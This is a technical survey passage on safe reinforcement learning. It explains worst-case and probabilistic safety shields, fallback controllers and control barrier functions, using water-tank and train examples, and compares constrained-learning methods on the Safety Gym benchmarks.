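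Whether a shield needs to block an action depends on the abstraction it was built from. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres would be harmless, but a shield built for 2 litres a second would still block it. A tighter model would give the agent more freedom.

Both proofs assume that the real tank behaves only as the abstraction allows, and the game has this assumption built in. If the environment makes a move that the abstraction rules out, the game enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the system always wins. They define the game this way because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

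Suppose the inflow to a real tank can reach 3 litres a second. The shield permits opening at 93 litres, but up to 9 more litres can arrive in the next three seconds, so the tank can overflow. Every action in the paradise state also counts as winning, so a shield built exactly to the definition stops blocking anything once it has registered an impossible move. A sensible designer would treat that event as an alarm and hand control to a fallback policy.

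If the model overestimates the inflow, the shield is still safe but restricts the agent more than necessary. For example, if the designer assumes 3 litres a second and the actual rate is 2, the shield forbids opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93.

### Accepting a small risk

Worst-case reasoning is too restrictive when a very unlikely failure is always possible. For example, a drone's sensor may fail once in a million readings. Ignoring that failure makes the model too optimistic, but allowing it at any moment, regardless of its probability, might leave the drone with no safe action. Probabilistic shields avoid both problems by using transition probabilities and a risk threshold.

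To work out an action's risk, the designer first computes p_min(s, h), the lowest achievable risk from s within h steps, recursively:

$$p_{\min}(s,h)=\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe},\\
0 & \text{if } s \text{ is safe and } h=0,\\
\min_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{\min}(s',h-1) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

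Suppose an open valve adds 2 litres to the tank in a given second with probability 0.1 and 1 litre otherwise. We can find the risk of opening it at 95 litres by working backwards from the last second. With one second left to hold, the probability of an overflow is 0 at 97 litres, 0.1 at 98 and 1 at 99. With two seconds left, it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 at 96 litres, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 at 97. Opening at 95 leads to 96 litres with probability 0.9 and to 97 with probability 0.1, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.028.

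| Level when the valve opens | Risk within 3 seconds | Risk within 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0 | 0 |
| 94 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 96 | 0.271 | 0.01 |
| 97 | 1 | 0.19 |

With a threshold of 0.05 and a horizon of three seconds, the shield permits opening at levels up to 95 litres, two litres more than the worst-case shield allows. With a horizon of two seconds, it also permits opening at 96 litres, where the true risk is 27%. The horizon must be at least as long as the delay between a mistake and its consequences.

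A shield with a very long or unlimited horizon may have to forbid nearly everything, because any event with a fixed chance of happening at each step will almost certainly happen eventually. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

The threshold doesn't have to be a fixed number. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits action a if

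$$c\cdot\mathrm{risk}(s,a)\le\min_{a'}\mathrm{risk}(s,a'),$$

where c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This rule always leaves the agent something to do, even in a state where every action is dangerous. A fixed threshold might leave nothing. However, if the safest action carries no risk, the rule forbids every action that carries any, however small c is (unless c is 0).

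### Why approving each action is not enough

The worst-case shield keeps the whole run safe by checking one action at a time, but this isn't enough when the requirement is a limit on the probability of harm. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with an agent that passes through four states. In each state it can choose A, which is harmless, or B, which leads to harm with probability 0.1. The designer wants the probability of harm over the four steps to be at most 0.1, so the agent may use B once.

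Suppose it uses B in the first state and nothing goes wrong. In the second state, B followed by A for the rest of the run again has a risk of 0.1. The shield permits B, and it will do the same in the third and fourth states. An agent that always picks B comes to harm with probability

$$1-0.9^4=0.3439,$$

more than three times the limit, although each of its actions passed the check.

The shield can respond in three ways: it can keep permitting B, because the agent could still finish the run safely from where it is; refuse B to an agent that has already used it; or refuse B altogether. The article takes the first option and accepts that the agent may then break the overall limit. It argues against the second, which requires tracking past risks, because such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they penalise the agent for risks that came to nothing. Refusing B altogether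 works here, but in other environments the same rule could leave the agent with no permitted action even though safe policies exist.

A designer who needs the overall limit can divide it among the steps. *RECREG* (2026) proves that if the risks allowed at each step add up to at most ε, the probability of a violation over the whole run is at most ε. The theorem assumes a backup policy that meets the limit from every starting state. In the example, an equal split allows 0.025 per step, which rules out B. Giving all 0.1 to the second step allows B only there. The limit holds under both splits, but the designer has to decide in advance at which step, if any, the agent may choose B.

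### Letting the agent spend a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave that decision to the agent. They add a number q to the state, which is the probability of harm that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit p. At each step the agent picks its action probabilities x and also announces a budget α(s′) for every state it might enter next. The shield accepts the choice if

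$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q
\quad\text{and}\quad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s')\text{ for every }s'.$$

Here β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The left-hand condition stops the agent from increasing its budget on average. The right-hand condition ensures that each state gets enough budget for at least one policy to stay within it.

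In the four-state example, the agent starts with a budget of q = 0.1. Harm is an unsafe state, so its budget has to be 1. If the agent picks B, the condition becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9α ≤ 0.1, so the next state's budget α must be 0 and the agent must choose A from then on. If it picks A, it keeps the full 0.1. It can also choose between A and B with equal probability, which leaves a budget of about 0.053.

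The safety proof uses the same observation. An unsafe state always has a budget of 1, and the average budget never rises above p, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state can't exceed p. This holds for every policy that bases its choice on the current state and remaining budget, including the poor policies an agent follows early in training.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if β is exact, the best policy under the shield achieves the highest reward of any policy within the limit. If β is only approximate, the reward approaches that optimum as β becomes more accurate, provided some policy stays strictly below the limit.

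The results assume a finite MDP with known probabilities for the safety-relevant transitions. The usual way to compute β is to repeat the recursion until the values settle. This approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early would underestimate it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, a variant that yields an upper bound.

This approach makes learning harder because the agent has to learn how to use its budget as well as how to act, and the state now includes a continuous number. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that training may converge more slowly than with other methods. *ProSh* applies the same idea without a known model.

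### Why a shield can't permit every safe policy

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield that doesn't ask the agent to announce budgets cannot, in general, enforce the overall limit without blocking some safe policies. They call a shield *safe* if it keeps every agent within the limit, and *permissive* if it never interferes with a policy already within the limit. When the limit is zero, the worst-case shield is both, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can be both.

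In their example, the environment sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and on each side the agent can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm. The probability of harm must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the harmful action on only one side is within this limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides is not. If the agent goes left and picks the harmful action, whether its policy is safe depends on what it would have done on the right, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the harmful action on both sides, it interferes with safe policies. If it permits the action on both sides, an agent can make harm certain. If it permits the action on only one side, it still interferes with the safe policy that takes it on the other.

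This seems to contradict the result of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, whose shield keeps the best safe policy available, but the two results differ in what the agent has to reveal. Before the fork, the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues requires the agent to assign a budget to each side, such as 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A suitable assignment exists for either safe policy but not for the unsafe one. In the framework of Heck and colleagues, the shield receives only the history and the agent's probabilities for its next action.

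Heck and colleagues describe two simple shields for that setting. The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. It adds up the extra risk along the observed path, weighting each step by the probability of reaching it, and blocks any further risk that would push the total over the allowance. The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible on the other paths, and permits a risk only after the agent has built up enough credit through safe actions.

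| | Four states in a row, limit 0.1 | Fork, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic shield | Permits B once, in any state | Permits the harmful action on both sides, so harm may be certain |
| Pessimistic shield | Permits B only in the last state, after A three times | Permits the harmful action on neither side |

The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit is met. The pessimistic shield does, but it blocks a lot and was overly conservative in the experiments by Heck and colleagues.

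*Saturated* shields lie between these. A saturated shield is safe, but permitting anything more would make it unsafe. In the fork, one saturated shield permits the harmful action on the left only, and another permits it on the right only. Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. Instead, they start from the worst-case shield and go through a record of an agent's choices, adding each choice to the permitted set if the enlarged shield would still be safe against the worst agent it allows. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can prevent a valuable one from being added later.

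They can also start with no record and build the shield while the agent is running. In that case they update it only between episodes. An update during an episode can break the guarantee, because the shield would then depend on the path the agent took.

Shields built from a record or during operation can leave an agent much more freedom than a worst-case shield. In a simulated drone delivery task with a limit of 0.2, the worst-case shield left about 21% of a reward-seeking agent's choices unchanged. The shield built from a record left 66% unchanged, and the one built during operation left 54%. These two shields stayed within the limit. But when the agent chose at random in the same task, neither permitted more than the worst-case shield did.

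These shields need more memory and time than the worst-case shield. In the drone task, the one built during operation used about 432 megabytes and handled 700 checks a second, while the worst-case shield used 2 megabytes and handled 2,700. The slower speed is still enough for many machines. Heck and colleagues also assume full knowledge of the MDP, which is a more important restriction.

Their experiments also show that a shield that checks each action separately can let an agent far exceed an overall risk limit. In a power-management task with a limit of 0.01, one such shield blocked no actions, and the agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479. The model was correct, so the failure came entirely from the rule for combining risks.

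### What the proofs need and what they leave out

Every guarantee above needs a sound model of the dynamics that matter for safety, and a probabilistic shield also needs the correct probabilities. If the model assumes that the tank gains 2 litres in a second with probability 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2, the risk of opening at 95 litres is 0.104, nearly four times the calculated 0.028.

The probabilities in a model often come from data, even when the method counts as model-based. Jansen and colleagues estimate how other moving agents behave by counting their moves in small training environments, and treat the frequencies as probabilities. In their 2026 paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that the statistical error in such estimates undermines a shield's guarantee, and they replace each estimate with a range.

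The designer also has to label the unsafe states correctly. A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision", but the drone could still hit a power line that the vision system fails to recognise or that the designer forgot to mark.

The proofs also assume that the shield can observe the state. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by 1 litre, the tank may hold 94 litres when the gauge reads 93, and opening the valve could cause an overflow. The designer would have to lower the limit for opening the valve to a reading of 92 and raise the limit for closing it from 4 to 5. In general, a shield with incomplete observations must permit only actions that are safe in every state consistent with those observations. Computing the best policy in these settings is hard and sometimes impossible, but it may still be possible to compute a cautious shield.

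None of the safety proofs use the reward, and leaving it out can make the model much smaller. Jansen and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that earns a reward for each passenger it picks up. A full model has to record which passengers are still waiting, and the number of combinations doubles with every pick-up point. But which passengers are waiting doesn't affect whether the taxi hits another car. In their experiments, the safety-relevant part of the model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. A designer can therefore compute a shield for a task even when the optimal policy is far too hard to compute.

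The proofs also do not depend on how the agent works inside, but some depend on what it outputs. The worst-case shield needs only the chosen action. The shields of Heck and colleagues also need the probabilities behind a randomised choice, and the budget shield needs an agent that can divide its remaining risk among possible futures. Alshiekh and colleagues' safety proof holds for any learner, but their proof that the learner still converges to the best permitted policy generally requires that the learner can observe the shield's state.

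## Fallback policies and continuous dynamics

The designer of the tank's shield could check every state because the model measured the level in whole litres. A train's position and speed vary continuously, so a designer can't list all its states. A shield also has to do more than block unsafe actions. If it blocks a moving train from accelerating, the train keeps moving, and some controller still has to stop it before the track ends.

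A shield therefore needs a safe alternative to every action it refuses, another one at the next step, and so on for as long as the machine runs. Control engineers call this requirement *recursive feasibility*, and a shield that meets it is *non-blocking*. Let W be a set of safe states and A(s) the actions the shield permits in state s. The requirement is that for every s in W,

$$A(s)\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad s'\in W\ \text{ for every } a\in A(s)\text{ and every state } s' \text{ that can follow.}$$

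A machine that starts in W therefore never leaves it. The winning region of a finite-state game has this property by construction, but for continuous dynamics the designer has to find W another way.

### When braking comes too late

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. A train at position x with speed v needs a distance of v²/2B to stop, so W is the set of states in which

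$$x+\frac{v^2}{2B}\le e.$$

Braking leaves the left-hand side unchanged, because each metre travelled shortens the remaining stopping distance by a metre. Braking is therefore a safe fallback everywhere in W. Accelerating is safe only if the train could do it for T seconds and still stop in time:

$$x+vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e.$$

Suppose the train travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and receives a command every 2 seconds. It needs 200 m to stop if it brakes now, and 261.5 m if it accelerates until the next command and then brakes.

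| Track left | Brake now | Accelerate for 2 seconds, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | Stops 100 m early | Stops 38.5 m early |
| 250 m | Stops 50 m early | Overshoots by 11.5 m |
| 200 m | Stops at the end | Overshoots by 61.5 m |
| 190 m | Overshoots by 10 m | Overshoots by 71.5 m |

A shield that checked only the next 2 seconds would let the train accelerate with 50 m of track left, because the train would cover only 41 m in that time. The train would then be moving at 21 m/s with 9 m left, and full braking would barely slow it before the end of the track.

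The correct shield blocks acceleration at 250 m, but it doesn't have to stop the train. After 4 seconds of braking, the train is moving at 16 m/s with 178 m left. Accelerating and then stopping would now take 177.5 m, so the shield can let the agent accelerate again.

### Four ways to check for a way out

The *Simplex architecture*, an older design from control engineering, pairs a complicated controller with a simple one. In Mehmood et al. (2021), an advanced controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module switches to a baseline controller if the advanced one could cause a safety violation. The designer must trust only the decision module and the baseline controller. The Boeing 777's flight control software combined a new primary controller with a secondary one based on the older 747. For the train, the baseline controller is full braking, and the switching rule is the acceleration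 test above. That rule depends on the physics, so worn brakes would make the switch come too late. Mehmood et al. also describe a variant in which even the baseline controller is a black box. This controller proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the decision module stores a sequence.

*Model predictive shielding* replaces a switching rule worked out in advance with a simulation at every step. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the procedure:

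1. Simulate the agent's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the fallback policy for up to N steps.
3. Permit the proposed action if the simulated fallback reaches a known safe set without passing through an unsafe state. Otherwise, use the fallback now.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback succeeds from it. In a recoverable state, the shield allows a proposed action only if the simulation confirms that the next state is also recoverable. Otherwise the machine follows the fallback, which keeps it in recoverable states until it reaches the safe set. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays safe. If the simulation runs out of time, the shield can treat the proposed action as unsafe without weakening the guarantee.

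The fallback has two parts. A recovery policy drives the machine towards a state where it can rest, such as hovering for a quadcopter or standing upright for a walking robot, and a stabilising controller keeps it there. Only the stabilising controller needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network, because the shield tests it in simulation before relying on it. A poor recovery policy makes the shield reject more actions, but does not make it unsafe.

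Some resting states are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest push, so Bastani adds a feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position that the system never leaves while the controller is active. The region consists of the states where a function V, which never increases under the controller, is below some value. The method requires polynomial equations of motion. Bastani has to approximate those of the cart and pole with polynomials, so the proof does not strictly cover the experiment.

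In that experiment, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of upright. On runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield, and it travelled further than with one. On runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded policy always was. A shield with the stabilising controller but no recovery policy was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it couldn't leave the region around its resting state.

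A *control barrier function* avoids simulating the future. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. If the state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)u under action u, the shield permits u when

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(s),\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the safety margin h changes. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it can do so falls to zero as the margin does, so the margin never becomes negative. The shield usually replaces a refused action with the closest one that satisfies the inequality.

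For the train, h can be the distance left over after full braking, e − x − v²/2B. The inequality then limits the acceleration a to

$$a\le B\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\Big).$$

With α = 0.3 and a speed of 20 m/s, the train may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² with 300 m left, must brake at no less than 0.25 m/s² with 250 m left, and must brake fully with 200 m left. With α = 0.1, it would have to brake at no less than 0.5 m/s² with 300 m left. The inequality must hold at every instant, so a controller that acts only every 2 seconds needs an extra margin.

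Finding h is the hard part. The simpler choice h = e − x doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, which the brakes can't alter immediately. The method also assumes differentiable dynamics in closed form. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues consider these assumptions hard to reconcile with the general setting of reinforcement learning.

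*Reachable-set methods* compute a set that contains every state the machine could enter, given bounds on the disturbances. Suppose a downhill slope can reduce a train's braking rate from 1 m/s² to as little as 0.8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the train needs between 200 and 250 m to stop. If only 230 m of track is left, braking might not stop the train in time, so the shield should have intervened earlier.

For complicated dynamics, the computed set is usually larger than the true one. Bastani warns that the error grows quickly in nonlinear systems, so a check may fail even when the machine is safe. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead works backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the worst disturbance could force a violation. It is the continuous counterpart of the safety game used for the tank. However, Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding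 with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for the train's position and speed, but a trillion for a machine with six variables. Goodall avoids this computation by starting with a linear fallback controller and a set that the controller is known never to leave.

| | Equations of motion | Disturbances | Safe set | Fallback |
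|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Needed to derive the switching rule | The rule must allow for them | States that the baseline controller can keep safe | A trusted baseline controller, except in the black-box variant |
| Model predictive shielding | An exact simulator | The original version assumes there are none | A set that the stabilising controller never leaves | A stabilising controller and any recovery policy |
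| Control barrier function | Closed form and differentiable | The designer must allow for them in h | States where h ≥ 0 | No separate controller, but some action must always satisfy the inequality |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Needed | Bounds needed | The algorithm computes it from the unsafe states | The algorithm computes it with the safe set |

### Proving the shield first and measuring later

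A designer who doesn't know how steep the track is can assume the worst, but the train will then brake earlier than it needs to. In Feng and colleagues' approach, a person proves that the shield is safe for every slope within some bounds, and the machine narrows those bounds as it runs and collects measurements.

The designer writes the model in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for programs that control physical processes. The model includes an invariant, a condition that defines W, and the designer must prove that:

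- every state that satisfies the invariant is safe;
- the invariant still holds after any permitted action and the motion that follows it;
- at least one permitted action always exists;
- tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one;
- each rule for calculating a bound from measurements is valid.

The third item is the non-blocking requirement. Proof software completed 27 of the 32 proof tasks from the four case studies automatically or with trivial help. Feng and colleagues estimate that an experienced user of the software could complete each of the other five in under an hour.

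Suppose the designer knows only that the slope never adds more than 0.2 m/s² to the train's acceleration. The guaranteed braking rate is then 0.8 m/s², so the shield must allow 250 m to stop from 20 m/s. Now suppose that the slope's measured effect is at most 0.05 m/s² at the train's current position, and that this effect can change by at most 0.0002 m/s² per metre. Over the next 250 m, it could rise to 0.1 m/s². The guaranteed braking rate is therefore 0.9 m/s², which reduces the stopping distance to 222 m.

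If the sensor noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s², a bound based on one reading needs a margin of 0.11 m/s² to have only a 10⁻⁸ chance of being wrong. Averaging 16 readings cuts the margin to 0.03 m/s², but readings from further back are less informative about the current slope. A learned *inference policy* decides which readings to combine and how much of a fixed *safety budget* to allocate to each new bound. The budget is the total probability of error that the designer accepts. The policy has to choose readings without seeing their values, because otherwise it could select the most favourable ones and make the track look flatter than it is.

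If the environment matches the model, the probability of any violation during the run is at most the safety budget. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps using them.

Feng and colleagues compared this adaptive shield with one whose bounds were fixed and with no shield. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Simulated task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with the fixed shield | Return with the adaptive shield |
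|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Neither shielded agent crashed during training or testing. The theorem predicts this when the simulator matches the model, so the result is weak evidence about real trains. The returns are more informative. In the bridge task, the fixed shield did not use the robot's observations, so the robot could not learn to cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

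### When the fallback gets in the way

A fallback designed only for safety can keep an agent from doing its job. Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap in a rotating wall. Its policy steers it toward the gap, the shield predicts a collision, and the fallback pushes the robot back. The robot tries again and the same thing happens. Banerjee and colleagues found that model predictive shielding often intervened more as training went on, because the agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal. The agent also had little chance to learn what lay beyond the wall.

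They measure this cost as *recovery regret*:

$$RR=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\text{fallback}}(s)\,\big(V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\pi_{\text{fallback}}(s))\big)\big].$$

The indicator is 1 in states where the shield takes over. V\*(s) is the best return available from state s, and Q\* is the return from taking the fallback's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The difference is the return lost by taking the fallback's action once, averaged over the states the agent visits.

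*Dynamic model predictive shielding* keeps the original safety test but adds a planner to improve recovery. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a sequence of n actions that earns as much reward as possible while passing only through recoverable states. It also counts the agent's estimate of the return available after the last step, so that it doesn't choose a plan that earns reward at first but little later. The machine carries out the first action and checks again. If the planner finds no such sequence, the original fallback takes over. The agent also learns from the planner's actions and receives a penalty for each proposal that the shield rejects.

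Banerjee and colleagues prove that the return lost in any one state is at most

$$2B_Q\gamma^{n}+\epsilon_m,$$

where B_Q is the largest error in the agent's estimate of long-term return and ε_m is the planner's own error, which vanishes as the planner examines more sequences. The regret therefore shrinks exponentially with the planning horizon. The rate can still be slow, because with γ = 0.99 a horizon of 5 reduces the first term by only 5%, and halving it takes 69 steps. The proof also treats the best sequence of actions as one that the planner may choose, although the planner has to stay in states from which the original fallback can recover. A weak fallback can therefore still rule out the best route.

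In the experiments, a horizon of 5 steps was enough to help considerably. Across eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the average number of interventions per episode fell from about 90 to 21. In one version of the hardest task, which had two thick rotating walls, the return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Both methods earned 11.6 in the easiest gate task, and the original method did slightly better on a simple car-and-hill task. Agents with shorter horizons eventually performed as well as those with longer ones, although planning one step ahead failed. This suggests that much of the gain came from a better estimate of long-term return, which the bound includes as B_Q. The method still requires an exact model without randomness, and its planner took 0.4 seconds per step, during which a train moving at 20 m/s would travel 8 m.

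Another option is to design the fallback for the agent's task from the start. In Anderson (2023), *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, the shield is an ordinary program that performs the agent's task and is simple enough to verify. For known environments, the method also improves this program during training.

### When no safe action is left

In theory, a non-blocking shield never runs out of safe actions, but wet rails or a disturbance outside the assumed bounds can take the machine out of W. Bastani's algorithm has no separate rule for this case, so it runs the fallback, which may fail.

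If the designer has a probabilistic model, the shield can choose the lowest-risk action, which Jansen and colleagues' relative threshold always permits. Without probabilities, the usual choice for a ground vehicle is to brake. A train at 20 m/s with 150 m of track left can't stop in time, but full braking halves its speed by the end of the track, removing three quarters of its kinetic energy. Braking is a poor default for machines that need to keep moving. A quadcopter can hover, but an aeroplane that slows too much will stall.

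The designer can also prepare a weaker requirement in advance. Suppose the train must stop at a signal, and the track is clear for another 50 m beyond it. If the train is 190 m from the signal and needs 200 m to stop under full braking, it can no longer meet the original requirement. But if the shield moves the stopping point to the end of the clear section, the train has 240 m, and the shield can guarantee that it stops in time, provided the brakes still work as the model assumes.

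## Benchmark experiments with cost-constrained learning

The proofs about cost-constrained learning assume exact averages, very small updates or near-perfect training at each step. None of these assumptions holds when a neural network learns to steer a simulated robot, so only experiments can show how well the methods work there.

### What a benchmark run measures

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend recording three things:

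- the average reward per episode of the final policy;
- the average cost per episode of the final policy, which should be within the budget;
- the *cost rate*, which is the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps.

Benchmark experiments rank every agent that exceeds the cost budget below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark comparisons have used only the final policy's reward and cost. Those measures are enough if training happens in a simulator and only the finished policy runs on a real machine. If the real machine has to learn, the cost rate during training matters most.

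Even a low cost rate can allow a lot of harm over a long run. If the budget is 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a run of 10 million steps can include 250,000 unsafe steps without ever exceeding it.

The cost rate also hides instability. A learner whose policies alternate between costs of 0 and 50 per episode has the same cost rate as one that stays at 25. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) therefore adds up only the cost above the budget at each policy update. With a budget of 25, the steady learner's total stays at zero, while the alternating learner's total grows by 25 every second update.

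### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provides a shared set of tasks for these measurements. A simulated robot has to reach a series of goals, press the correct buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must keep out of marked danger zones and avoid fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. Each step with an unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. The layout changes with every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route.

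Of the three robots, Point moves on a flat plane with one control for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs and twelve joints. Combining the robots with the three tasks and two hazard densities gives 18 constrained environments.

Ray and colleagues set a cost budget of 25 per episode. They tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which both keep each new policy close to the previous one. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which predicts how an update will affect cost before making it. The table gives averages over three runs per environment, scaled so that ordinary PPO scores 1. "Excess cost" is the final policy's cost above the budget.

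| | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Point | Return, Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 1.01 | 0.55 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the cost budget, but they earned only a quarter to a third as much reward as PPO, which ignores costs. CPO earned most of PPO's reward, but it exceeded the budget by more than half as much as PPO did. With the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO.

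This result contradicted the original CPO experiments, in which CPO controlled cost better than a Lagrangian method. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones. However, they left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO a safety margin in the original experiments. They tuned every algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show any of them at its best.

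PPO drives straight through danger zones, so there may be no safe policy that can match its return. A return of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that the agent earned a third of what was possible within the budget. The Doggo results are more clearly a failure of learning. Doggo learned to walk under PPO, and the simpler Point robot learned under the Lagrangian methods to avoid hazards while still earning some reward, but Doggo didn't learn to do both under any method.

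### Changing how the multiplier moves

The ordinary Lagrangian update responds to the accumulated excess cost. Control engineers call this *integral control* and know that it tends to overshoot and oscillate. Stooke and colleagues added the other two parts of a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a standard device in industrial control. After each policy update, they compute

$$\lambda_k=\max\{0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\},$$

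where Δ is the current cost minus the budget, I is the running total of Δ (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The designer chooses the three coefficients. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary method.

When Doggo had to press buttons, cost swung repeatedly under the ordinary method at budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the swings. Stooke and colleagues then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude in four environments, with four runs per setting. The proportional term reduced total excess cost in all four environments when K_I was below 0.1. In another experiment, a derivative term removed the overshoot left by the proportional term.

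They also found that raising K_I alone to 0.1 removed the swings in cost, but the multiplier jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier was fairly steady and the agent could keep improving its reward.

Once cost has settled at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, and the multiplier consists entirely of the integral term. The new terms can therefore reduce the swings, but a learner whose multiplier starts at zero still has to exceed the budget to build the multiplier up, as in the one-step example with a safe and a risky action.

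Changing the scale of the rewards can make all these settings unsuitable. If every reward is ten times larger, the right multiplier is ten times larger too, and a controller tuned for the old scale responds too weakly. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the cost gradient at each update to the same length as the reward gradient. With this change, learning in one Point environment looked almost the same whether they divided the rewards by 10, left them alone or multiplied them by 10.

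Later results were less favourable to PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes adding the remaining budget to the state, found no significant difference between a PID and an ordinary Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning. On a simulated arm task called Reacher, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. The paper also gives the spread of costs while a car learned to reach goals:

| | Mean cost | Cost that 1% of results exceeded |
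|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 68 |
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 16.7 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.7 | 83 |
| Remaining budget in the state | 0.2 | 0 |

PID control had a lower mean than the ordinary Lagrangian method but a worse tail, which averages alone would not show. The method that included the remaining budget in the state did far better on both measures with a similar task score, but it was the paper's own method.

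### Present performance on Safety-Gymnasium

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a newer suite that researchers now often use. The suite has navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym, and velocity tasks in which a simulated walking robot must move forward as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit.

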